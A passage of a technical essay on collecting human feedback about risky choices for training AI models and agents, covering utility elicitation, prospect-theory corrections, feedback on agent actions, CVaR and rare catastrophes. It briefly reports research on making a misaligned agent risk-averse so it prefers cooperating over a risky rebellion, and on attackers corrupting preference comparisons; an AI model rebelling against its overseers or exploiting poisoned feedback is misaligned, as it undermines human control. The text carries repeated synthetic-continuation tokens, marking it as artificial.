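The correction cuts the average error from 0.20 to 0.09 for years of life but raises it from 0.07 to 0.15 for money. Whether it helps can therefore depend on the kind of outcome, and nobody has yet run the comparison for chatbot responses.

The test depends on trusting the trade-off utilities, and that trust is based on the proof, because the experiments show only that the methods disagree. Participants always answered the trade-off questions first, so practice or fatigue may explain some of the differences.

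### Finding an outcome that varies finely

The trade-off method works only if the questioner can adjust an outcome until the rater is indifferent. Wakker and Deneffe note that the outcomes don't have to be numbers, but an outcome that creates indifference has to exist. As with certainty equivalents, a limited set of whole responses may not contain one. Using a mixture instead, such as a 70% chance of one response and a 30% chance of another, would bring back the probability weighting that the method avoids.

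Minutes of user time are the best substitute when the main harm of a bad response is wasted work. They can be varied as finely as we like, raters understand them, and each question is quick to read. A developer can measure how long users actually need to repair each response and then look up its utility. In the example sequence, 32 minutes is halfway between 28 and 36 minutes, so a formula that takes 32 minutes to repair has a utility of about 0.38.

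For other responses, the rater has to provide the link. In the ibuprofen example, a developer could ask how long a delay would make the correct answer as bad as an immediate referral to a pharmacist, and then give the referral the utility of that delay. This is close to a time trade-off, and it has biases of its own. *Correcting biases in SG and TTO* argues that uncorrected standard gamble scores are too high, and that time trade-off scores, though lower, are probably too high as well. The method also fails for serious harm. A rater may feel that no delay of a correct answer is as bad as two days of stomach pain, and a rater who names one anyway is probably guessing.

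The number of errors is a cruder scale. Errors come in whole numbers, so if a rater's true steps are about two errors long, rounding can shift an answer by a quarter of a step. Errors also differ in seriousness, so the scale suits long outputs with many similar mistakes, such as misspelled words in a transcript, but not a short medical answer in which one mistake matters more than all the others.

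A third possibility is to use a large pool of responses to one prompt, ordered by an existing reward model. Two poor responses replace the 5 and 10 minutes, and the developer searches the pool for the response that makes the options equal. With 100 responses, each search takes up to seven choices. Suppose the five responses in the finished sequence have rescaled rewards of 0, 0.15, 0.35, 0.62 and 1. Their utilities are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The curve u = z^a, described earlier for turning rewards into utilities, fits these points to within about 0.04 with a = 0.65.

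Raters would have to read many new responses for this search. If a rater takes 50 seconds to read each one and 30 seconds to choose, four steps of seven choices take nearly 40 minutes. That is too slow for every prompt but practical for checking the curve on a few. The search also assumes that the rater agrees with the reward model's order, so the developer should confirm the final ranking with ordinary comparisons.

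With any of these scales, the developer can choose where the sequence starts but not where it ends. One rater's fourth answer may be 45 minutes and another's 60. To put both on a scale with the same anchors, the developer has to extend the shorter sequence or estimate values between its points.

### Errors along the chain

Each answer becomes part of the next question, so errors carry forward. If every answer has an independent error of the same typical size, the total error grows with the square root of the number of steps. In Wakker and Deneffe's example, the ninth value has three times the error of the first. In the spreadsheet sequence, a typical error of 2 minutes per answer would grow to about 4 minutes by the fourth answer.

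These errors may be tolerable in practice. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues simulated their effect on the 2016 measurements and found it negligible. When they asked participants for the fourth value in a sequence of gains a second time, the two sets of answers were almost perfectly correlated. But participants answered those questions with sums of money, which they could set to the nearest euro. A pool of responses has larger gaps, and each gap adds to the error.

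A developer can check a sequence by changing the two fixed outcomes. In the spreadsheet example, the rater could compare an option that takes 21 minutes on heads and 0 on tails with one that takes 15 minutes on heads, and first find the number of minutes on tails that makes the second option equally good. With that same number on tails, the rater should also be indifferent when the heads outcomes are 21 and 28 minutes, 28 and 36, or 36 and 45.

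Besides making random errors, raters can save effort by adding the same number every time, which makes their utility look linear. In Wakker and Deneffe's experiments, 16 of 81 people did this. Some of them may really have had linear utility, but we can't tell which from their answers alone. As with bisection, raters also have a reason to misstate early answers if the developer carries out one of the gambles.

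The proof also assumes that a 50% chance has the same weight in every question, but the outcomes spread further apart as the sequence grows. *Range-Fixed Trade-Off Method* (2026) cites evidence that people give less weight to the same chance of a gain when the amounts are larger. It therefore uses gambles with three outcomes, whose best and worst outcomes stay the same from question to question. In each question, one gamble offered a 10% chance of 6,000 yuan and the other a 10% chance of 5,000. Both also offered a 40% chance of nothing and a 50% chance of an amount from the sequence.

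Fifty-five participants completed both versions. As the researchers predicted, the original method made utility look more sharply curved. The power curves they fitted to each person's utility had an average exponent of 0.64 with the original method and 0.83 with the fixed range. But the two versions also used different probabilities and fixed amounts, so the changing range may not explain the whole difference. For the spreadsheet task, three-outcome gambles would also be harder for raters to understand.

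### Mixing gains and losses

The trade-off method fails if a sequence crosses the reference point. Suppose every minute of repairs is equally bad, but a user expects to spend 25 minutes on them, so anything shorter feels like a gain and anything longer like a loss. When all the outcomes are gains, tails has a weight of 0.42 and heads 0.58 under the 1992 parameters, so the rater's steps are 5 × 0.42 / 0.58 = 3.6 minutes. Once both amounts on heads exceed 25 minutes, heads has a weight of 2.25 × 0.45 = 1.02. Tails still has a weight of 0.42, so the steps shrink to 2.1 minutes. The developer would wrongly conclude that each additional minute is worse than the one before.

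This problem especially affects responses because nobody knows what raters compare them with. A rater who expects the quality of current chatbots may see half of a pool of responses as gains and the other half as losses. It can help to state an expectation in the question, such as that the user expects an instant, perfect formula, which makes every delay a loss. However, the rater may not adopt the stated expectation.

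To measure loss aversion, a questioner has to cross the reference point deliberately. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007), in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory*, developed a way to do this for known probabilities without assuming a form for the utility or weighting curves. The simpler method of 2016 also works for unknown probabilities, and it starts with three questions. In minutes saved or lost relative to what the user expects, a rater's answers might be:

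1. A coin flip between saving 40 minutes and losing 18 is as good as no change.
2. A coin flip between saving 40 minutes and no change is as good as saving 16 for certain.
3. A coin flip between losing 18 minutes and no change is as good as losing 8 for certain.

If the value of no change is zero, the first answer means that w⁺(0.5) × U(+40) + w⁻(0.5) × U(−18) = 0, where U includes loss aversion. The second answer means that w⁺(0.5) × U(+40) = U(+16), and the third means that w⁻(0.5) × U(−18) = U(−8). Substituting these into the first equation gives U(+16) = −U(−8), which again doesn't contain the weights. Losing 8 minutes is as bad for this rater as saving 16 is good, so the rater's λ is 16 / 8 = 2.

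The values +16 and −8 can then be the first steps of two sequences on a single utility scale, one going up through gains and one going down through losses. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues measured six steps in each direction, for both known and unknown probabilities, in sessions that averaged 40 minutes.

A developer who needs only λ can stop after the three questions and replace 2.25 in the corrected standard gamble with the rater's own λ. The formula still requires the weights w⁺ and w⁻. To measure these for each rater too, the developer has to ask about more gambles, using outcomes whose utilities the sequences have already established.

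## Collecting feedback on agent actions with uncertain outcomes

An AI agent may edit files, send messages or steer a robot, and the results depend partly on things it doesn't know or control. Each action is therefore already a lottery over outcomes, so the developer doesn't have to invent a gamble, as they would for chatbot responses. The developer does have to decide whether raters give ex ante feedback, judging an action by the outcomes it could have had, or ex post feedback, judging it by its actual outcome.

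### A careful action and a reckless one

Suppose an agent has to upgrade an online shop's database overnight. It can back up the data first or upgrade without a backup. The utilities below are for a rater who maximizes expected utility.

| Action | Outcome | Chance | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up first | The upgrade works, an hour later | 95% | 0.9 |
| Back up first | The upgrade fails and the shop closes for an afternoon while the agent restores the data | 5% | 0.6 |
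| Upgrade directly | The upgrade works at once | 80% | 1 |
| Upgrade directly | The upgrade fails and destroys the data | 20% | 0 |

Backing up first has an expected utility of 0.885, and upgrading directly has 0.8. A rater who sees the whole table prefers the backup.

Now suppose the rater sees only one run of each action. The rater prefers the direct upgrade when both worked, because it saved an hour. The rater also prefers it, by 1 to 0.6, when it worked and the careful upgrade failed, which happens in only 4% of pairs. The direct upgrade therefore wins 80% of all comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the actions alone will give it a reward about 1.4 higher than the careful upgrade. This is the wrong ranking, and collecting more comparisons will make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

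Averaging helps if the reward model scores outcomes instead of actions. The agent can then try each action many times in a simulator, and the average scores will approach 0.885 and 0.8. The direct upgrade scores either 1 or 0, so the agent needs about 90 runs of each action before the gap of 0.085 is twice its standard error.

The scores also have to be cardinal, meaning that they reflect how much better one outcome is than another. Scores of 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0 would keep the outcomes in the same order but give the careful action an average of only 0.49. Averaging also fails if the harm is too rare to occur in the sample or appears after the record ends, as when nobody notices corrupted orders for a month.

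Even when averaging works, it determines how risk is treated without the rater's input, and the rater might violate the independence axiom when choosing between the two actions before their outcomes are known.

Ex ante feedback takes the rater's view of risk into account, but someone has to give the rater the outcome probabilities, usually from a simulator or records of similar actions.

### Judging the decision instead of the result

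Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose a preference model that ignores luck. The usual model assumes that people compare two stretches of behaviour by the total reward in each, so it can favour a bad decision that happened to pay off. Their alternative assumes that people compare regret, which here means the expected reward that an agent gives up by not acting optimally:

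regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)].

V*(s) is the expected future reward from state s if the agent always acts optimally. Q*(s, a) is the expected future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts optimally. In the database example, V* is 0.885. Backing up first has a regret of 0 and upgrading directly has a regret of 0.085, whatever the outcome. If the probability of each choice follows the logistic formula with a β of 8, the rater prefers backing up first 66% of the time, even when it failed and upgrading directly worked.

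Knox and colleagues give the example of an agent that can play safe, for a reward of 0, or take a risk with a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of losing 10. The risk is worth taking if the reward for winning is 11, but not if it is 9. Error-free comparisons of outcomes are the same in both cases, because winning beats playing safe and playing safe beats losing. If the comparisons are based on regret instead, both risky runs beat the safe one when the reward for winning is 11 and lose to it when the reward is 9. They prove that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret always identifies the optimal policies, with or without noise.

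They also tested the model on people, in a game where a delivery van crosses a grid and has to avoid sheep. After excluding participants who didn't understand the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these better than the total-reward model, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 (guessing gives 0.69). With small training sets, it also led to near-optimal driving more often. The model did better because people also cared about where the van ended up, such as how close it was to its destination. Nothing in this game happened by chance, so the data don't show whether raters forgive bad luck.

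Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and the interface. A developer who wants feedback on decisions should therefore ask for it explicitly, for example with "Judge the agent's decision by what it could have known at the time." Stopping the record just before the outcome and listing what could happen next is safer still, because an outcome can't influence raters who haven't seen it.

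### When raters have wrong beliefs

When raters judge decisions instead of outcomes, their feedback depends on what they believe. Suppose a rater thinks that a direct upgrade destroys the data only 1% of the time. For this rater, the direct upgrade has an expected utility of 0.99, so it beats the backup. A developer who assumes that the rater knows the true figure of 20% will mistake the rater's false belief for caring less about data loss. If the other three utilities stay the same, the developer will infer that losing all the data has a utility of at least 0.425, since 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.425 = 0.885.

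Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, address this problem for raters who judge an unfinished stretch of behaviour. They assume that a rater adds up the rewards so far and adds a personal estimate of what will follow from the final state. The learner fits both parts but keeps only the rewards. Under their axioms, these rewards correctly represent the rater's preferences between lotteries even if the rater is wrong about what will follow.

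"Eliciting Human Feedback with Gambles over Responses and Uncertain Agent Outcomes" tested this method with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same rewards from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when the two stretches of behaviour being compared ended in the same state, because the estimates of the future then cancelled out.

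Marklund and Van Roy also argue that long records can replace lotteries, because the share of time spent in each state serves as a probability. A rater could compare 100 direct upgrades, 20 of which destroyed data, with 100 careful ones. But their first axiom is that the rater ranks lotteries by expected total reward, so this approach can't show whether the rater violates expected utility. Also, 20 certain losses in 100 upgrades differ from a 20% risk on a single upgrade, a problem shared by gambles stated as frequencies.

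For a single decision, the simpler remedy is to state the probabilities in the question.

### Robot actions and simulated raters

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies what goes wrong when a learner assumes that raters maximize expected utility but they follow prospect theory instead. The study used no human subjects and generated every preference from a formula.

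The setting is a simulated robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. It has seven actions: go forward, slow down, stop, turn left, turn right, go forward-left and go forward-right. Tung and colleagues simulated each action 50 times in each scene, with pedestrians reacting differently from run to run, and treated the 50 results as the action's lottery. They described each result by five features, with these true reward weights:

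| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Progress towards the goal | 0.30 |
| Smallest distance to a pedestrian | 0.10 |
| Smoothness of the path | 0.05 |
| How far pedestrians had to swerve | −0.20 |
| Number of collisions | −0.25 |

Three kinds of simulated rater compared pairs of actions. The first followed expected utility. The second used Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters for prospect theory, though with a slightly different weighting curve. The third had stronger distortions, with a loss aversion of 3 instead of 2.25. The second rater weighted a severe loss that occurred in one run out of 50 at about 8% instead of 2%, and the third weighted it at about 14%.

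Two learners then fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the choices. The first assumed expected utility and estimated only the reward weights. The second also estimated the parameters of prospect theory. Tung and colleagues tested both learners on scenes not used in training. They measured what they call action regret, which is how much worse a learner's chosen action was than the one the simulated rater would have chosen.

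- **Expected-utility rater.** The expected-utility learner had the lower regret. The other learner had parameters it didn't need, which made it less efficient with limited data.
- **Both prospect-theory raters.** The prospect-theory learner had much lower regret, and its regret fell steadily as the number of comparisons grew. The expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher.

The expected-utility learner can account for a rater's caution only by changing the rewards. Suppose a collision is the only loss, and ignore the curvature of the value function. With the 1992 parameters, when the probability of a collision is 2%, the rater acts as if a collision were about nine times as bad as it is. At 50%, the rater acts as if it were only about twice as bad, so no single collision weight fits both cases.

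As expected, each learner did best when its assumptions matched the formula behind the data, but real raters may follow neither formula. Learners were scored on whether they picked the action that the simulated rater would pick, so when that rater follows prospect theory, a learner does well by reproducing the rater's distortions. If the developer considers those distortions mistakes, the learned reward weights are more useful than the predicted choices.

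### Inferring utilities from a person's own actions

A developer can also watch what people do when they face the risks themselves. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, infer a person's utility function from their actions in a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. They assume that the person maximises the expected utility of total reward.

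Researchers asked 15 members of their lab to plan their moves in a five-step game with four levels. At each step, a player could take a fixed payment and stay at the same level, take twice as much with a one-in-five chance of dropping a level, or take nothing for a one-in-three chance of moving up. Payments at the top level reached €1,000. Participants said what they would do for many combinations of level, step and winnings so far. For 10 of the 15, the answer depended on how much they had already won. This makes sense for someone who would gamble with €1,000 in hand but not with nothing. A model that considers only the current level and the remaining steps cannot explain it.

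The same people answered eight standard gambles. In each, they gave the chance of winning €5,000, and otherwise nothing, that they would consider as good as a sure sum between €10 and €2,000. Lazzati and Metelli then checked how well four utility functions explained each person's moves. For each function, they calculated the percentage of the best possible expected utility that the person would have given up if that function were correct.

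| Utility function | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Square root of total winnings | 13% |
| The person's own standard-gamble utility | 22% |
| Total winnings | 28% |
| Square of total winnings | 45% |

Utilities from the standard gambles explained the moves of 10 participants better than total winnings did, and those of only three worse. For one person, they reduced the shortfall from 56% to 2%. But using the same square-root utility for everybody did better on average. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people can't apply their utility for a single gamble to a series of decisions, and that the square root may happen to suit this particular game. Probability weighting could also have distorted the standard gambles. The study can't separate these explanations because it relied on hypothetical choices by 15 colleagues.

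Developers have a reason to test gamble-based utilities on complete tasks before relying on them. Watching people act can't fully replace asking them about gambles, because two participants' moves fitted all four utility functions almost perfectly. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can explain the same behaviour in one environment and still recommend entirely different policies in another. Observing the same person in several environments reduces the number of utility functions that could explain their behaviour.

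### Copying, correcting or choosing an attitude to risk

Once a developer has separated what raters value from how they treat risk, the agent still needs its own attitude to risk. The developer can copy the raters' attitude, treat it as a bias and remove it, or impose a different one. If the developer does none of these, the agent may keep whatever attitude its underlying model already has. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compares six models with 100 people on three tasks and finds that some models have stable risk attitudes that can differ from people's.

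Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that the right way to set an agent's attitude to risk depends on its role. An assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in a user's name is a proxy, and it misrepresents the user if it is much bolder or more timid than they are. Other agents are more like off-the-shelf tools, which people use to get good results. For these, the developer may set the risk attitude or limit its range, since few people would want, for example, a self-driving car that copies a reckless owner.

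They illustrate the disagreement with a financial adviser who secretly stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a very risky bet and wins. If the client was cautious only as a strategy for getting money, the client has lost nothing. But if the client objects to the risk itself, the adviser acted against the client's values regardless of the outcome. On the second view, ex post feedback leaves out part of what the client cares about.

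Correction is most clearly justified when caution defeats the user's own aims. For example, someone who always picks the safest investment will probably retire with less money than they could have had. In that case, a developer can use the corrected utilities to choose actions by expected utility, as Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommend. The agent can still be averse to risk in money or time after correction. If a second lost hour is worse for a user than the first, their utility function is curved, which is compatible with expected utility.

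An agent can copy a user's risk attitudes only if they are measured well, and Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that hypothetical lotteries do this. The estimated attitudes change with the stakes, the probabilities and the context, and the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. They prefer to observe real behaviour or ask people how willing they are to take risks in general. This is a serious objection to estimating a risk parameter from gambles over money and using it to manage someone's calendar. The objection is weaker for gambles over the outcomes that the agent might cause, especially if the developer tests the predictions on new choices. An agent also can't learn from a general self-report how bad it would be to destroy the shop's data, even if it can learn that the user is cautious.

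A developer who imposes a risk attitude often uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average utility in the worst fraction α of cases. With α at 10%, backing up first scores 0.75, because half of the worst 10% of cases have a utility of 0.6 and the other half have 0.9. Upgrading directly scores 0.

Several recent papers apply such objectives to human feedback. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) adds CVaR to the preference training of language models, using responses labelled by how harmful they are. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model whose level of caution can change during use, whereas an earlier method fixed it during training. This would let one agent serve both cautious and bold users.

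Raters' mistakes also do more harm when the agent optimises CVaR. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, learn rewards from comparisons, some of which an attacker has reversed, and then optimise CVaR. They point out that an error about the worst cases can count up to 1/α times as much as in an ordinary average, or ten times as much if α is 10%. Their method gives less weight to comparisons involving behaviour the learner is still very uncertain about. In simulations with four kinds of attack, this reduced the agent's losses.

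A risk attitude imposed on an agent can also be consistent with expected utility theory. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) train language models to value their own resources by the utility function u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), where x is in dollars. An agent with this utility function values a 50% chance of $100 about as much as a certain $38. They want a misaligned agent to prefer cooperating for a modest, reliable payment over attempting a risky rebellion. They describe the attitude in a short character statement and train the model to behave as if that statement were always in its context.

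The results varied by model. When the format of the decisions changed, the two Qwen models chose the intended option at least 90% of the time, compared with 46–57% for versions trained on worked examples or preference pairs. On the two Gemma models, those simpler methods did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious in every close decision. The Gemma models' attitude to risk carried over only weakly to decisions about a user's money, so an agent that is careful with its own resources may not be as careful with someone else's.

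### Attitudes that no ordinary reward function can express

Suppose a developer wants an agent to prefer a certain total reward of 5 to a 50% chance of 11. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that adjusting the rewards usually can't produce this kind of risk aversion in every environment. An ordinary reward function scores each step using only the current state and action, and the agent maximises the discounted total. If two such functions rank all possible sequences of steps in the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then the totals from one are a positive multiple of the totals from the other plus a constant. Exponential, isoelastic (power or logarithmic) and quadratic risk aversion all require a nonlinear transformation of the totals, which a second reward function therefore can't provide.

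For example, whether Lazzati and Metelli's participants took a gamble depended on how much they had already won, and a reward based on the current step alone can't take this into account. The theorem has exceptions, such as environments where each state can be reached in only one way. The state then reveals the whole history, so the rewards can represent any curve. The simplest example is a chatbot that gives one response and stops.

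For other agents, the developer can add a running total to the state or give a single reward at the end of each run. Either change allows a curved utility, but some attitudes to risk still can't be represented.

| Attitude to risk | Separate reward for each step | Single reward for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral towards total reward | Yes | Yes |
| Each extra unit of total reward matters less | No | Yes |
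| Loss aversion from a fixed reference point | No | Yes |
| CVaR | No | No |
| Probability weighting | No | No |

The last two attitudes fail because they violate the independence axiom, which any ranking by expected reward satisfies. Suppose a disk fault destroys the shop's data one time in five, whatever the agent does. The worst tenth of cases is then a total loss for both actions, so CVaR no longer favours the backup, even though backing up would still help whenever the disk works. An agent with this attitude can stop being careful when something else might go badly wrong. Both this agent and one that copies a rater's probability weighting also fail to meet the individual premise of Harsanyi's theorem.

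A developer can still train an agent to maximise CVaR, but needs more than a fixed reward function. For any threshold b, the agent can minimise its average shortfall, which is how far its total falls below b on average. The developer then searches for the b that maximises b − (average shortfall) / α. In the original example, the best b is 0.9, which gives a CVaR of 0.9 − 0.015 / 0.1 = 0.75. The disk fault lowers the best b to 0, so the developer has to repeat the search whenever the environment changes.

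## Actions with a small chance of catastrophe

In the database example, the direct upgrade destroyed the data one time in five, so anyone who watched a few dozen upgrades would have noticed the risk. Many dangerous actions fail far less often. Suppose an agent tidying a user's project folder can either work slowly and safely or run a command that saves two minutes but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting all the user's files.

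If every lost minute is equally bad, a rater who maximises expected utility accepts the fast command as long as losing the files is less bad than losing 20,000 minutes (2 / 0.0001), or 333 hours. How the rater learns about the risk affects this limit, although it shouldn't.

A rater who watches 100 runs has a 1 − 0.9999^100 = 0.995% chance of seeing a deletion, so about 99 raters in 100 will see only quick successes. The remaining rater will usually see one deletion, which makes the risk look 100 times as large as it is. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion, a rater would have to watch about 30,000 runs, which takes 83 hours at ten seconds each.

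A rater who reads the probability has the opposite problem of overweighting it. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve for losses gives a probability of 0.0001 a weight of 0.0001^0.69 / (0.0001^0.69 + 0.9999^0.69)^(1/0.69) = 0.00173, about 17 times the true probability. With a loss aversion of 2.25, the deletion counts about 39 times too heavily.

| What the rater knows | Worst loss for which the rater accepts the command |
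|---|---|
| 100 runs without a deletion | No limit |
| 100 runs with one deletion | About 200 minutes |
| The stated risk, under expected utility | 20,000 minutes |
| The stated risk, with 1992 weighting | About 1,150 minutes |
| The stated risk, with 1992 weighting and loss aversion | About 510 minutes |

The factor of 17 is an extrapolation. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) found no empirical tests of probability weighting below 1%. They use a different curve, published by Richard Gonzalez and George Wu in 1999. At 1%, the 1992 curve overweights the probability by a factor of 4, and the median version of the 1999 curve by a factor of 9. At 1 in 10,000, the factors are 17 and 132. If a developer corrects answers about very rare events, the size of the correction therefore depends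 mostly on which formula they choose.

### Decisions from experience and from description

Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa choices between simple gambles. Half read the probabilities. The others clicked two buttons, each of which produced random outcomes from one of the gambles. They could sample for as long as they liked before making a single choice for real money.

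In one problem, people chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the probabilities, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average.

Most of the students who sampled stopped early. They made a median of 15 draws across both buttons, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem about losing 32 points, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent draws also mattered more than early ones. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A rater who saw a deletion early in a long session might therefore give it less weight by the end.

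Later work confirms the gap but finds it smaller. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found an average gap of 10 to 13 percentage points, depending on the definition. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe, as in the file example, and in those choices it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. Small samples were the largest cause. When people chose when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. The gap shrank but did not disappear when researchers removed almost all the sampling error.

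*Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices* (Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, 2025) cites analyses in which people gave even more weight to rare outcomes they had sampled than to rare outcomes they had read about. The unlucky rater may therefore exaggerate a frequency that is already 100 times too high. In the paper's own experiments, people who compared a described option with a sampled one weighted the probabilities of both in the same way. Comparing one agent's stated risk with another agent's recorded runs may therefore avoid one source of bias, but most of the recordings still won't show a deletion.

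A developer can reduce the distortion by asking the rater about many uses together. A thousand uses of the fast command save 33 hours and have a 9.5% chance of deleting the files at least once. Under the 1992 curve, the rater gives that chance only 1.7 times its proper weight, and 9.5% is within the range that researchers have measured. This approach treats 1,000 savings of two minutes as worth the same as 33 free hours, which a rater might reasonably dispute.

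### Why a catastrophic anchor hides ordinary differences

The fast command is itself a standard gamble. The sure outcome is a two-minute delay, the best anchor is no delay, and the worst anchor is deletion. Suppose the rater considers deletion as bad as losing 40 eight-hour working days, or 19,200 minutes. If deletion has a utility of 0 and no delay has a utility of 1, a two-minute delay has a utility of 0.9999, an hour's delay 0.997, and a lost working day 0.975.

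Ordinary measurement errors are much larger than these differences. In an earlier calculation, estimating a utility with 25 well-chosen bound queries gave a standard error of 0.05, which on this scale equals 960 minutes, or two working days. If β is still 8, reducing it to the equivalent of two minutes would take about 5.8 million answers. A reward model trained on these utilities has the same problem, because a prediction error of 0.01 equals more than three hours of the user's time.

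Health economists face this problem when the worst outcome in a standard gamble is immediate death. *Testing the internal consistency of the lottery equivalents method using health outcomes* describes such gambles as too insensitive for minor and temporary illnesses. The usual remedy is chaining, in which minor harms are measured against a moderate harm, and the moderate harm is then measured against the catastrophe.

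### Chained gambles

In each question below, success means no delay, and the rater gives the chance of failure at which the gamble is as good as the sure outcome.

| Sure outcome | Failure | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Two-minute delay | An hour's delay | 1 in 30 |
| An hour's delay | A lost working day | 1 in 8 |
| A lost working day | All files deleted | 1 in 40 |

If success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of u(y), indifference at a failure chance of q means that u(x) = (1 − q) + q × u(y). We can rearrange this as

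1 − u(x) = q × [1 − u(y)].

Each harm is therefore a fraction q as bad as the next. Multiplying these fractions shows that a two-minute delay is 1/30 × 1/8 × 1/40 = 1/9,600 as bad as deletion. The rater should accept the fast command, because its risk of deletion is 1 in 10,000, slightly lower than 1 in 9,600.

The answers are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. If every answer is too high by a factor of 1.5, the result is too high by a factor of 3.4. If the errors are independent and typically of that size, the result is typically off by a factor of about 2. The decision in this example is close enough that a 5% error in a single answer could reverse it.

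Chaining makes the questions easier to answer, but it can make the bias worse because systematic errors don't average out. A rater with a loss aversion of 2.25 and no probability weighting would accept a failure chance of 1 in 21,600 if asked about deletion directly. The same rater's answers to the three chained questions multiply to about 1 in 98,000, because loss aversion lowers each one. With the full 1992 parameters, the direct question gives about 1 in 2 million and the chain gives about 1 in 17 million.

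Health studies have found the same kind of discrepancy. *The Internal Consistency of the Standard Gamble* (Oliver, 2003) reports that utilities are often higher when a moderate harm replaces the worst outcome in the chain than when people answer directly. Oliver tested five corrections on 30 people in London, using gambles over years of life. Only the correction that adjusted for loss aversion and left the probabilities unchanged made the answers more consistent than no correction.

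A shorter chain leaves less room for these errors. Delays can vary by the minute, so a developer can use the trade-off method, in which probability weighting cancels, to compare delays of two minutes, an hour and a working day. Then only the link from a lost day to deletion needs a gamble. Repeating that gamble with a lost week instead of a lost day is a useful check. If a week is five times as bad as a day, the acceptable chance of deletion should also be five times as high.

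### A survey with risks down to one in a million

Cooper and colleagues used chained gambles to measure how people in the UK value life satisfaction. Their 300 participants saw five life situations, from a very happy life to one of serious illness, loneliness and money trouble, with death as a sixth outcome. In each question, participants chose between having one situation for certain and taking a gamble that would lead to either the next better or the next worse one. The chance of the worse outcome started at 1 in 2. If the participant refused the gamble, the chance fell to 1 in 5, 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on, down to 1 in 1,000,000.

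Participants also acted as policymakers and chose between giving everybody the same outcome and adopting a policy that would help most people and harm a few. They would live under the policy themselves, without knowing how they would fare.

The median participant accepted a 1 in 5 chance of their own death, but not 1 in 2, to move from the worst living situation to the next worst. When choosing as a policymaker, the median participant accepted 1 in 100 but not 1 in 10. Excluding gambles with death, 73% of participants were more cautious when choosing policy than when choosing for themselves. Raters may likewise be more cautious with users' files than the users would be. The comparison isn't exact, because a policy that harms one person in 100 is sure to harm somebody, while a risky command may harm nobody.

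Developers should expect the practical difficulties that the survey had. Utilities near the top of the scale were so close to 1 that rounding could make them look equal, so the researchers calculated them on a different scale and converted them afterwards. About 17% of participants left at least one gamble undecided. Some said they lacked context, found it hard to decide for others or disliked questions about death. Without the lethal gambles, the completion rate was 90%.

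The answers were also coarse. Below 1 in 10, each probability was a tenth of the one before, so a participant's switching point could be anywhere within a factor of 10. Multiplying three such links widens the range to a factor of 1,000. Even if the developer uses each interval's midpoint on a logarithmic scale, as Cooper and colleagues did, the product could be wrong by a factor of 32 in either direction.

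Adjusting for probability weighting changed the conclusions substantially. Average life satisfaction in the UK was 7.45 out of 10. Judging by the median utilities from the policy gambles, giving everyone 5.69 would be as good as the actual distribution. That is 1.76 points below the average. Cooper and colleagues also estimated this gap in three other ways, and all three gave smaller figures. When they applied the median weighting curve from the 1999 study, the largest of the four gaps was 0.74. With the curve of that study's most extreme participant, who would overweight a one-in-a-million chance by a factor of about 30,000, it was 0.36. Much of the apparent caution could therefore come from how people treat tiny probabilities, but nobody has measured how they treat them.

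### Raters who refuse every risk

Some of Cooper and colleagues' participants refused policy gambles with even a one-in-a-million chance of death. Some raters will likewise refuse any risk of deletion. If they mean this literally, they violate the continuity axiom, and no finite number can represent how bad they consider deletion.

The developer could record the lowest limit consistent with the refusal. Someone who rejects a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of deletion to save two minutes considers deletion worse than losing 2 million minutes, so the developer would record 2 million. But if one rater in 100 has this limit and the rest say 19,200, the average roughly doubles, to 39,000. If the questionnaire had gone down to 1 in 10 million and the rater had still refused, the average would be 219,000. The average would therefore depend mainly on the smallest probability the developer offered.

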